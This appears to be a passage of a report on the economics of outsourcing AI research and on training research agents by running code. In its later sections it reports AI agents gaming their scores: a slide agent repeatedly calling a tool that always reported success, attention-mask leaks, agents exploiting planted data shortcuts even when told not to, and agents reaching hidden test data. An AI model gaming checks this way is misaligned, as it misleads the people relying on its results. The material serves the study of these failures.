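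Biotechnology firms buy and sell research that they cannot specify in advance. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied 580 agreements in which one company, typically a large drug maker, paid a smaller one to do research. The funders mainly worried that researchers would spend the money on other projects or on work of mostly academic interest. The contract could specify the experiments if the parties had already identified a drug candidate. Without a candidate, the funder was more likely to have the right to end the project at any time and take broad rights to its results.

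The threat of losing those rights discourages the research firm from diverting effort, while payments due on termination discourage the funder from ending a good project just to seize it. An AI laboratory could fund a search for a new training method on similar terms. It might pay for three months of work, then either continue or pay a fee to end the contract and take the method, including any uses that neither side had planned. The supplier would face similar temptations, such as using the laboratory's chip time for its own model or publishing a result that the laboratory wanted to keep secret.

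Smaller firms seem to obtain more control rights when they are in better financial health, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts. Lerner and Merges found this pattern in the 200 biotechnology contracts they examined in *The Control of Strategic Alliances*. Drug companies also differ widely in how much research they buy. According to Fulghieri and Sevilir, Merck spent 95% of its research budget in-house, while Novartis entered an $800 million research alliance with Vertex Pharmaceuticals. Companies can therefore buy research even when the contract cannot specify the discovery, though this affects the terms.

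### Robin Hanson's argument about size

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), the economist Robin Hanson used research on what firms make themselves and what they buy to defend Drexler's picture of many separate AI services. He defined a lump as a large set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently by separate services. Drexler's critics, including Ngo and Shah, expected that efficiency would produce large lumps. Hanson compared their view with Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms.

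Most economists now reject that prediction. In Hanson's summary, a firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expected similar limits to apply to AI, and added that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure. He attributed part of technology companies' size to other causes, such as patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

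The comparison confuses the size of a firm with the breadth of an AI system. One laboratory could own hundreds of specialised agents, and thousands of small firms could rent the same general model. The limits on firm growth are therefore weak evidence about how many tasks one system will perform. They are more relevant to how much research a laboratory will outsource, but Hanson's own criteria favour keeping much of it in-house.

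The choice of training recipe is one of a laboratory's central decisions, and secrecy makes contracts harder to write, as Arrow's argument implies. Unpublished results give in-house researchers a further advantage. Suppose an update rule has 40 plausible variants, only one of which works, and each costs $5,000 to test. A laboratory that has already seen 30 of them fail can find the right one for at most $50,000, while an outsider without those records may have to spend $200,000. The laboratory could share its list of failures, but the list would be just as useful to a competitor.

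Access to large computers has a similar effect. A method that cuts training costs by 1% saves $5 million on a $500 million run but only $5,000 on a $500,000 run. The few laboratories with the largest runs can therefore pay the most for the method, and an independent supplier depends on them to test it at full scale.

AI may also remove some of the limits on firm size that Hanson had in mind. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that many of these limits come from human nature. People communicate slowly, know things they cannot easily explain, and may shirk when nobody is watching. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. If agents also improve by learning from the data they generate at work, a firm's costs may fall as it grows, which would favour concentration.

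How much work an AI laboratory would keep in-house depends on whether it can trust its agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design agents that do not shirk and so need no monitoring. But they compare specifying an agent's goals to writing an incomplete contract, and warn that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising. A laboratory with a million agents would still need ways to catch bad work, and the cost of this could limit its growth, much as management costs limit a firm's growth in Coase's theory.

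### What laboratories already buy

Environments are the clearest example of something AI research needs that laboratories can buy from outside. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley bets big on "environments" to train AI agents* that several companies, including Mechanize, Surge and Mercor, were building them for leading laboratories. Mechanize, a start-up, offered engineers salaries of $500,000 for this work, and Surge and Mercor had grown by supplying laboratories with data from human experts. TechCrunch also cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Because this spending was only under discussion, it is better evidence of the scale of demand than of actual sales.

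An environment may contain many tasks, often written by experts in the relevant field. People in the industry told Epoch AI that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 (*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, January 2026). At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks.

Make-or-buy theory helps explain why this trade works. An expert can write a task about fixing a software bug without knowing how a laboratory trains its agents, and several laboratories can use the same task. A laboratory can try a sample before it orders thousands more. It then trains the agent itself, so the supplier doesn't need to learn which method it used or how well the agent performs.

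Developers also share environments through the Environments Hub, which Prime Intellect opened in August 2025. Others can use these environments to train or test models. The Hub works more like a public code library than an exchange with competing bids, and Prime Intellect can earn money by renting out the chips people run the environments on.

Other firms sell training as a service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, launched Tinker in October 2025. The customer chooses an open model, supplies the data and writes the training procedure, and Tinker runs it on Thinking Machines' chips and handles hardware failures. A small supplier could use such a service to train a research agent without owning a computer cluster, but it would still need good environments and knowledge of what researchers want.

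Rented models come closest to finished research agents. The main example in *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is Google's Deep Research, which searches the web repeatedly and writes a report. OpenAI and Anthropic have since imitated it. Hadfield and Koh describe Codex, which OpenAI released in May 2025 for multi-step software engineering tasks. Such products can help with literature reviews and experimental code, but their makers sell them for a wide range of work, and AI research is a small part of it.

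Google Cloud began offering a more specialised service, AlphaEvolve, to selected customers in December 2025. The customer supplies a program and a way of scoring it, and the service repeatedly rewrites the program and keeps the better versions. Google had already used AlphaEvolve to make one routine in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. For an AI laboratory, buying the service for this purpose would be very close to buying a faster training routine. However, the service is not a trained agent, because it relies on general models and a search procedure.

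The organiser of a research contest pays for a result without specifying who or what should produce it. The ARC Prize 2025, run by a non-profit foundation, offered $700,000 to the first team whose program solved 85% of a hidden set of visual puzzles within a limit on computing power. The best team reached about 24%, so nobody won that prize. A contest avoids Arrow's paradox because the organiser can measure a program's performance before paying for it. But a contest also reveals what the organiser wants, and the ARC Prize required winners to publish their methods. A laboratory looking for a private advantage in training would have to change the publication rule and accept that others would learn what it wanted.

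An AI laboratory therefore mostly buys inputs to its own work. Environments, expert-written tasks and hosted training help it produce its own agents, while rented models supply general skill that it can direct. None of these is much like the specialist agent for failed training runs described earlier.

### Judging research done elsewhere

If laboratories buy finished research, they have to tell good work from bad. This is fairly easy for a faster routine, which the laboratory can time on its own machines, although a supplier may tune its product to the test. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers of agents to worry about this kind of benchmark gaming and to rely partly on recommendations from other users. A new training method is harder to judge because a gain in a small experiment may disappear in a large one.

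A research proposal offers even less to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

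With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The best model's 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance, and small differences between models mean little. But a rapid improvement in judgement would probably have shown up in the rerun, and none did.

Suppose a laboratory must choose between two proposals, one worth $1 million and the other worth nothing. Choosing at random yields $500,000 on average. A judge who is right 60% of the time raises the average to $600,000, and one who is right 77% of the time raises it to $770,000. A laboratory would still want its experienced researchers to make the choice, even if an AI model could do it for almost nothing.

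Poor judgement alone is not a reason to keep research in-house, because a laboratory has to judge its own researchers' proposals too. Williamson insists that a cost matters to the choice only if it differs between the market and the firm. But a laboratory can watch its own researchers work, read their failed experiments and compare their past predictions with what happened. An outside supplier has more opportunity and more incentive to leave out the failures. *TASTE* also concerns proposals, which are harder to assess than finished work whose code and results a buyer can reproduce.

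### Agents that search, negotiate and check

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI could make markets much cheaper to use. Finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are largely office work, which agents may be able to do at very low cost. A laboratory's agent could request quotes from a hundred suppliers, test each supplier's agent on sample problems and check every delivery. If the costs that Coase identified fell far enough, firms might buy much of what they now make.

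In the earlier example, suppose agents cut the cost of handling the purchase from $40,000 to $10,000. Buying the faster routine now costs $70,000, which is less than the $80,000 it costs to make. But agents may also reduce the cost of managing the work in-house. If that cost falls from $25,000 to $10,000, making the routine costs $65,000 and the laboratory still does not buy it. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make firms larger if it did more to reduce the cost of organising, or smaller if it did more to reduce the cost of using the market.

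When communication takes little effort, buyers can also receive more offers than they can evaluate. Shahidi and colleagues point to the job market, where many firms now report several times as many applications as in earlier years because applying has become easy. A laboratory that invited proposals for new training methods might receive thousands of plausible ones. Agents could check the code and rerun small experiments, but if they judge ideas as poorly as the models in *TASTE*, the laboratory's researchers would have to read many of the proposals themselves.

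Secrecy might matter less if AI became far more capable. Chatterji and colleagues consider a future in which AI-enabled firms can discover one another's intellectual property despite any effort to hide it. A laboratory that shared its methods with a supplier would then reveal little that competitors could not discover anyway. It would also be harder for the laboratory to profit from a new method, whether developed in-house or bought, because competitors would soon have it too.

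Agents might offer a less drastic solution to Arrow's paradox. A laboratory could send an agent into a sandbox run by a neutral party, where it would read the seller's method, test it and report only how much training time it saved. The operator would then erase the agent and its records, which it could not do with a person's memory. The laboratory would learn the method's value without learning how it works. This would suit a routine or method whose benefit can be measured in a small test. If the gain appeared only at full scale, the sandbox would also need the laboratory's training recipe and thousands of its chips, and the laboratory would have to trust the operator with its own secrets.

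## How do agents learn research by running code?

Training a research agent with reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. The most direct way to score an attempt at AI research is to run the agent's code and measure how well it works. Researchers call the result, along with any error messages, execution feedback. In experiments so far, learning from this feedback has improved agents' typical attempts but has not consistently improved their best ones, which matter more for discovery.

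### One training cycle

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to find faster update rules. The agent receives the question and the codebase, proposes a change, runs the new script in a sandbox and revises it until it submits a final version. A program then scores that version. The score might be 0 if the script crashes and otherwise 1 divided by the loss it reaches in 25 minutes, so a lower loss earns a higher score.

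A single score is hard to interpret because some questions are easier than others. The system therefore has the agent make several separate attempts at the same question and compares each score with the group's average. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write the calculation in essentially this form:

g = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt i)

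new parameters = old parameters + γ × g

Here n is the number of attempts, rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and r̄ is the average score. The term ∇ log p(attempt i) is the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make attempt i more likely, and γ sets the size of the shift. The update makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. This method is called a policy gradient because the way a model chooses its actions is called its policy.

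Suppose one attempt out of four crashes and scores 0, while the others score 0.30, 0.31 and 0.35. The average is 0.24, so the differences from it are −0.24, +0.06, +0.07 and +0.11. The update makes the crash much less likely and the other three attempts more likely. The best attempt is reinforced less than twice as strongly as the worst one that ran, so the agent mostly learns to write code that runs.

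The update also treats all the steps of an attempt alike, so a pointless edit in a successful attempt becomes more likely too. Useful steps appear more often in high-scoring attempts, but it takes many attempts for this difference to outweigh chance.

Developers often use a version of this method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of GRPO that divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

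### Testing ideas on two research problems

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues turned two research problems into environments to test whether language models could improve their research ideas by learning from the results.

The first concerned pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It used nanoGPT, a small public codebase whose users compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. To keep run times about equal, Si and colleagues instead gave every run 25 minutes and scored it by 1 divided by the final loss.

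The second concerned post-training, which adapts a model after it has learned to predict text. The task was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, within a time limit, to solve mathematics problems, and the score was its highest accuracy on a validation set. The starting code used GRPO, so the models had to improve on the same kind of algorithm developers use to train research agents.

In both environments, a language model described an idea in words, anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture, and an automated system tested it. The system prompted a language model to write ten versions of the code change. It sent back versions that did not fit the codebase, allowing up to two revisions, and kept the first that fit. It then found available chips and ran the experiment.

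Most ideas produced valid results when a capable model implemented its own proposals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a leading model of late 2025, got valid results for 90% of its 50 pre-training ideas and 84% of its 50 post-training ideas. When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, those rates fell to 78% and 42%. An idea's score therefore depends partly on which model writes the code, and a good idea can score 0 if the implementation fails.

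### What search achieved

Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts earlier ideas and their results into its prompt. In the first round, the model proposed new ideas. In the second, half its ideas were variants of earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the other half had to differ from what it had already tried. The share of variants grew in later rounds. Each of the ten rounds tested 50 post-training ideas or 80 pre-training ideas.

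The best post-training idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting code and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced this idea in the third round. It had found that a plain policy gradient with a group average, similar to the formula above, worked better here than full GRPO, and it then tuned the settings.

In pre-training, the best idea reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9 minutes for the starting code. The best human entry at the time took 2.1 minutes. Claude 4.5 Opus found the 19.7-minute recipe by combining architecture changes with better settings, and it was the only one of three models that kept improving through later rounds. In a separate comparison, three rounds of search with GPT-5 did clearly better than the same number of independent ideas, so feedback helped beyond giving the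 model more tries.

The typical post-training idea still did no better than the starting code. When Si and colleagues grouped these ideas by model and type, each group's average accuracy was between 44.4% and 48.4%. Search succeeded because it tested hundreds of ideas and built on the few good ones.

### What reinforcement learning achieved

Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds in the post-training environment, and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds in the pre-training environment. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

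Much of the increase in the average may have come from fewer failures. In pre-training, the starting code had a loss of 3.255 and would score 1/3.255, or about 0.307. If every idea that ran had scored the same, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and an average of 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The model could have achieved the whole increase by proposing ideas that were easier to implement, without improving on the starting code.

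The model's behaviour during training fits this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning quickly became shorter. The model also converged on two simple pre-training ideas: replacing one method of normalising the network's internal values with another, and averaging the parameters from successive training steps. These accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

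The team tried three remedies. Including earlier results in the model's instructions made no clear difference. Rewarding longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking but did not raise the scores. Penalising ideas that resembled those of the previous round kept the ideas varied but did not markedly improve the scores. The team stopped these trials early, so the results are weak evidence that such remedies fail.

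The experiment also does not show that search is generally better than reinforcement learning, because search used some of the strongest models then available and reinforcement learning started from a much weaker one.

### Training for the best result

A research team needs one idea that works, and it can throw away the rest. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective to reflect this. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, E[R]. Their method maximises

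log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the score and a larger β gives more weight to the highest scores. In the update, each attempt's push is exp(βR) divided by the group's average of exp(βR), minus 1. The table applies both objectives to the four attempts in the earlier example, with β set to 50. The two columns have different scales, so only the signs and proportions are comparable.

| Score of attempt | Push when training for the average | Push when training for the best |
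|---|---|---|
| 0 (crashed) | −0.24 | −1.00 |
| 0.30 | +0.06 | −0.73 |
| 0.31 | +0.07 | −0.56 |
| 0.35 | +0.11 | +2.29 |

The second objective makes only the best attempt more likely, so code that merely runs is not enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small value gives too little reward for the slight improvements that come later. They also start many attempts from promising earlier solutions so that improvements can accumulate.

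One method trains the model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution. One problem was to speed up a GPU kernel, a routine that runs on the chips used for AI. On an H100 chip, the resulting kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. On the older A100, it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531. The method updated the model 50 times per problem, with 512 attempts per update. Generating the attempts and training the model cost about $500 per problem.

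Reinforcement learning can improve the best result when developers design it to do so. This would suit a laboratory that wants one faster training routine. It is less relevant to a supplier of research agents, because the training does not aim to improve the model on other problems.

Researchers have since proposed several changes to the learning signal. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity and reports more varied code than the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues on two mathematical problems, although code that looks different can still use the same strategy. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) returns to the nanoGPT problem and reports a lower loss than ordinary reinforcement learning in the same amount of time. Updating the model may not be necessary, since *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific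 Discovery?* (2026) reports that a fixed model with a growing memory of past attempts makes such discoveries more efficiently.

### What a training run costs

Running the experiments is the resource-intensive part of this training. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model can generate many attempts at once on shared chips, so an additional attempt takes little extra compute. But each experiment needs its own sandbox and its own time on a chip, so the resources needed to run code grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

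As an illustration, take a modest run with 100 updates. For each update, the agent makes 16 attempts at each of 8 questions, and each attempt uses one GPU for an hour:

100 updates × 8 questions × 16 attempts × 1 GPU-hour = 12,800 GPU-hours

With 128 GPUs, the developer can run all the attempts for one update at once, and the whole run takes at least 100 hours, or about four days. With 16 GPUs, it takes more than a month. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments cost at least $25,600. The developer must also pay for running and updating the agent, and for any training runs that fail.

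Si and colleagues' pre-training experiment was larger than this, although it involved only one question. Each update involved testing 128 ideas, each on eight GPUs, so running them all at once would take 1,024 GPUs. If every idea had run for the full 25 minutes, one update would have used about 430 GPU-hours and all 68 updates about 29,000.

These experiments used a very small model. If each attempt in the illustration needed 100 GPU-hours, the total would be 1.28 million GPU-hours. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train agents on small experiments, although Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas worked at larger scale. Developers could also train an agent on predicted results without running its code, which would save GPU time and avoid some of the safety risks.

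Zhou and colleagues, at Meta, still had agents run real code but made the experiments much smaller. They worked with Kaggle-style data-science competitions, where code takes long to run mainly because the datasets are large. They had language models take the structure of 60 competitions, move it to new subjects and generate small datasets that follow a hidden rule. They did not shrink the existing datasets because that would have made the original test sets and leaderboards useless for scoring. The resulting 848 training tasks had 50 to 200 examples each, and the average time to run a piece of code fell from 196 seconds to 14.

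An attempt that runs code 20 times would then take 5 minutes instead of 65. At 5 minutes per attempt, the 12,800 attempts in the illustration would take about 1,100 GPU-hours.

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on these tasks and tested them on 22 real competitions. The smallest model went from three medal-level results to five, the middle one from four to five, and the largest from three to six. Versions trained to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the original 60 competitions got three, four and five. They report a relative gain of 20% to 67% over imitation, a difference of only one or two competitions per model.

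A second test, with 62 competitions, gives better evidence that the skill carries over. With a set of tools not used in training, the largest model submitted valid solutions to 84% of the competitions, up from 71%, compared with 18% for the imitation-trained version. With another set of tools, the trained models' scores rose only slightly, so the benefit depends on the tools.

### Producing environments in quantity

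The illustration used eight questions per update, or 800 over the whole run if none repeats. Buying 800 expert-written questions at $1,000 each would cost $800,000, about 30 times the price of the computing. A developer can reuse questions, but the agent may then learn their answers instead of a general skill. Generating questions automatically could make a large and varied supply much cheaper.

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used GPT-5 to build environments from scratch. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine learning topics, with a task and dataset for each, and the system searched a public library for a matching real dataset. GPT-5 then wrote the starting code and the scoring script, and tried the task itself. When something crashed, it either repaired the code or started again. The system found usable data for 914 topics and produced 555 working environments.

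"Working" here means that the code runs to the end and returns a finite score. GPT-5 never beat the starting code on 195 of the 555 tasks, despite up to 256 attempts at each. Some of these tasks may be hard problems valuable for training, while others may have no solution or a faulty score. The checks do not distinguish between them.

The team collected about 34,000 attempts by GPT-5 and kept 17,000 after filtering. Training only on attempts that beat the starting code worked better than training on all of them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate these examples, and their average scores on MLGym, a separate set of research tasks, rose by 6% to 9%. On MLAgentBench, another set of tasks, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, although results varied a lot between the three evaluation runs. Untrained models often got stuck repeating edits that did not help, and the trained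 ones mostly escaped these loops.

These models learned research skills from automatically built environments, but only by training on GPT-5's attempts. Execution feedback determined which of those attempts were used, and the models' own attempts were not scored during training. A model trained this way has little opportunity to discover a strategy that its teacher never used. Cai and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in the same environments as the natural next step. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) also relies on stronger models' attempts, in environments for 281 post-training tasks built from research papers.

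In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI built environments from research papers. One agent turns a paper's research question into a task with starting code and a scoring program. A second agent, which cannot see the first one's solution or the test data, implements the paper's method to set a baseline. A third reviews the instructions and the scoring. The team tried this on 213 papers and got 180 environments, then made 30 more with a different model, for a total of 210 in 18 fields. Only six of the first 180 concern machine learning. The rest cover subjects such as robotics, chemistry and climate science.

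Even with this division of labour, 79% of the first 180 environments needed repairs before they passed. Of the repair records, 37% described a way to raise the score without doing the intended work. Human experts later rated the environments highly for separating good solutions from bad ones, but were less sure that the environments could resist shortcuts or that tasks would leave room for improvement after a single idea.

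The team then tested four models on 120 of the environments. Each model had three sessions of up to an hour and began each new session with the code and notes from the last. In 68 environments, at least one model beat the paper's method as the second agent had implemented it. This criterion is generous because the models had 12 chances between them in each environment. The tasks are also simplified versions of the original research problems, so beating that implementation does not mean improving on the paper.

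The test also did not train the models, so any progress between sessions came from the inherited work or the extra time. The results show that the environments leave room for improvement and can distinguish strong models from weak ones. Training environments need both properties, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether training in these environments would make a model a better researcher.

### Noisy and delayed scores

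Suppose 16 attempts at a faster update rule all leave the training time unchanged, and run times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, as in the sample project. The luckiest attempt will then seem about 3.5 minutes faster on average. A search procedure that just keeps the best score will adopt this attempt and build on it. Repeating the most promising runs would catch most of these errors but takes more computing.

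Agents don't always take this precaution. In the sessions where Wang and colleagues could recover the necessary figures, 73% of the improvements that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the reported standard error. For the much stronger Claude Opus 5, the share was 44%.

Reinforcement learning copes better with random noise because it averages over many attempts, although it may need more of them. Systematic errors are more serious because, in the analysis of Yang and colleagues, a consistent bias in the scores limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains. If short experiments consistently favour methods that learn fast at first and then stall, an agent trained on those experiments will learn to propose such methods.

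A delayed score is harder to learn from because an agent may edit and run code 20 times before getting it, and the score does not show which steps helped. On a difficult task, every attempt in a group may fail and score 0. The agent then learns nothing from an hour of computing on 16 GPUs, because every score equals the average and there are no differences to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by giving partial credit, so that an agent that cannot yet win a medal can still learn to submit a valid solution. Their agent could earn 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for submitting a valid file, and up to 0.6 for passing four performance thresholds, from the median competitor's score to a gold medal.

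Partial credit can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides and gave it a small bonus for every successful action. One tool reviewed the slides without changing them and always reported success. The agent was usable after 200 training steps, but it increasingly called this tool instead of making slides, and by step 500 it did almost nothing else.

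### Ideas that exploit the test

The slide-making agent is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work. In AI research, a proposed change can do this by letting a language model see the text it is supposed to predict. A model usually processes a whole passage at once during training and testing, and a mask hides the later words at each position. If the change lets information past the mask, the model's loss falls sharply because it can read the next word instead of predicting it. But the model is useless for writing, where the next word does not exist yet.

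Si and colleagues encountered this several times while developing their pre-training environment. They then had the model predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the final test, so that there was no later text to read. They also kept the test's settings fixed and, in the post-training environment, put the scoring code where the automated system could not change it.

An exploit does more damage in training than in a single test. Suppose 15 honest attempts each score 0.31, while a leaking model reaches a loss of 0.1 and scores 10. The average is about 0.92, so the honest attempts all fall below it and become less likely, while the leak becomes far more likely. The agent need not intend to cheat, because the update reinforces whatever scored well. Subtler exploits can have a similar effect on repeated search. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research loops that narrow to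 a few kinds of edit because these reliably improve the measured score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

Many models already exploit such opportunities without further training on research tasks. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, rows from the same user appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. The shortcut raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new users. The agents, which used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, exploited shortcuts in 57% of runs. An explicit instruction not to do so lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points, and most of the agents usually showed that they had recognised the problem.

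Developers can expose this kind of shortcut by basing the training score on hidden test data, but they have to keep the agent from accessing it. Wang and colleagues' evaluator loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before running an agent's code. Even so, in 22 of the 480 series of sessions, the agent got access to hidden test material or to another run's graded results.

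## Must a research agent be free to run any code it writes?

Running code is the most expensive part of training a research agent, and it also gives the agent chances to cheat. Whether a developer could do with less of it depends on three claims that people often treat as one:

- AI research needs experiments, because someone has to train a model with a new update rule to find out whether it works.
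- Training a research agent needs trial and error, because an agent cannot learn the job just by reading about it.
- The trials must allow arbitrary code, because an agent that picks from a fixed menu cannot find anything its designers left out.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. An agent could learn entirely from papers and then propose experiments for people to run. A program that only chooses among ten learning rates could still learn by trial and error. If only experiments are essential, a supplier can train an agent on text and leave its customers to run the code. But if agents must learn by running arbitrary code, every supplier needs chips, sandboxes and people to secure them.

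*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes machine learning research as a cycle of changing code, launching experiments, reading the results and choosing the next move. Running code also helps with smaller steps. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) gave agents research papers and codebases with key functions removed, and asked them to write the missing code and reproduce the results. Agents that could run and debug their code outperformed those that followed a fixed procedure. But this evidence is about agents at work, and an agent that needs to run code at work may have learned its skills another way.

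### Levels of access

A developer can choose how much freedom an agent has to run code, both in training and at work. More freedom lets the agent try more ideas, but more can go wrong.

| Access | What the agent can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No execution | Write plans or code that people may run later | Bad advice |
| Fixed menu | Choose among settings or components that people have prepared | Wasted experiments |
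| Free code in a sandbox | Write and run any program, with set data and a set budget | Tampering with scores, or escape through a flaw in the sandbox |
| Free code with network access and large computers | Also download data and software, and use many chips | Damage to other systems, theft of data, heavy spending |

### What a fixed menu leaves out

Early automated machine learning (AutoML) methods chose from options that people had set in advance. The simplest methods tune numbers such as the learning rate. Neural architecture search chooses the layout of a network. People specify the types of layer and the ways to connect them, and a program tries combinations and keeps the ones that perform best. The program learns from real experiments but never writes its own code.

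Suppose the team in the sample project gives a search program ten learning rates, five batch sizes and four update rules. The program can find the best of the 200 combinations, but it cannot find the new update rule the team wanted. *RecHarness* (2026) makes the same criticism of AutoML, which struggles with changes such as redesigning a loss function because no list of settings contains them. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) points out that an agent that edits code can change the search space.

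In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued that components designed by people bias the search towards the kinds of algorithm already in use. Choosing a good menu of components also takes researchers' time, which AutoML is supposed to save. On some menus, advanced search methods did only slightly better than random choice, which suggests that the people who wrote the menu had already done most of the work of finding a good algorithm.

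Their alternative was a menu of 65 basic mathematical operations, of the kind taught by the end of high school. Each candidate algorithm was a sequence of these operations in three parts, which set up a model, made predictions and learned from examples. The search began with empty programs. In each cycle, it copied the best of a few randomly chosen programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program in the population. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. On simple image-classification tasks, it also found known techniques such as averaging a model's parameters over training.

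The difficulty was the size of the search space. Even for a trivial task, a good algorithm could be as rare as one in 10¹² programs. At 10,000 programs per second, a single processor core would need about three years to test that many at random, and a thousand cores would need 28 hours. The search was feasible only because the tests were tiny. If each test took 25 minutes on eight GPUs, as in the nanoGPT experiment, nobody could search this way. Language models make free-form search more practical because their training makes them more likely to propose sensible programs.

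*AutoML-Zero* also shows that a developer can give an agent a lot of freedom to invent algorithms without giving it much freedom to affect the computer. Its programs could express a wide range of learning algorithms, but they could read and write only a small virtual memory, with no access to files or a network. An agent restricted in this way cannot use the ordinary software on which most AI research depends.

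More recently, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) had language models improve a small training script, either by choosing values from a menu of 14 settings or by freely editing the code. A model with 27 billion parameters reached an error score of 0.9814 by editing the code and 0.9908 with the menu (lower is better). A model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9910 by editing the code and 0.9904 with the menu, so the smaller model gained nothing from the extra freedom.

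But free editing still did worse than the best classical search methods, which used the menu without a language model. A hybrid of a language model and a classical method also beat free editing, at 0.9763. Where people already know which settings matter, a careful search of those settings can beat an agent that rewrites the code. The argument against menus is strongest when the goal is to find something nobody has thought of yet.

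### Free code within limits

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which agents can write any code but need permission for anything expensive. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The agent works in an isolated software environment without GPUs. It sends requests to five services, which train models, run them, offer leading models that can generate training data, score finished systems, and supply sandboxes for other computing.

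Each run has a key with a budget and a list of permissions. Every service checks the key before starting work and records the cost afterwards. When the budget runs out, the services reject further paid requests and stop any training in progress. The researchers can remove a whole service or hold a single setting fixed, such as the learning rate, to test how much each freedom contributes.

In the main experiment, six leading models each tried to improve a smaller open model on five benchmarks, with $500 to spend on each. They could change the training data, the training settings and the harness, the program that carries out a model's commands. Meng and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that each agent achieved:

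share = (final score − initial score) ÷ (1 − initial score)

Claude Opus 5 raised the smaller model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 17.67% to 50.33%. This was about 0.40 of the largest possible gain, calculated as (0.5033 − 0.1767) ÷ (1 − 0.1767). Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.48 on this measure over the five benchmarks, the highest of the six agents. Scores rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of agent and benchmark.

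Opus 5 achieved much less when it could change only the training data. The smaller model succeeded in 6 more of 300 attempts at the software tasks and 5 fewer of 267 attempts at command-line tasks. When Opus 5 could change only the harness, the scores rose by 17 and 12 percentage points, but that test used a different target model, so the results are not directly comparable. Each result comes from a single run, and the agents saw the test tasks while they worked.

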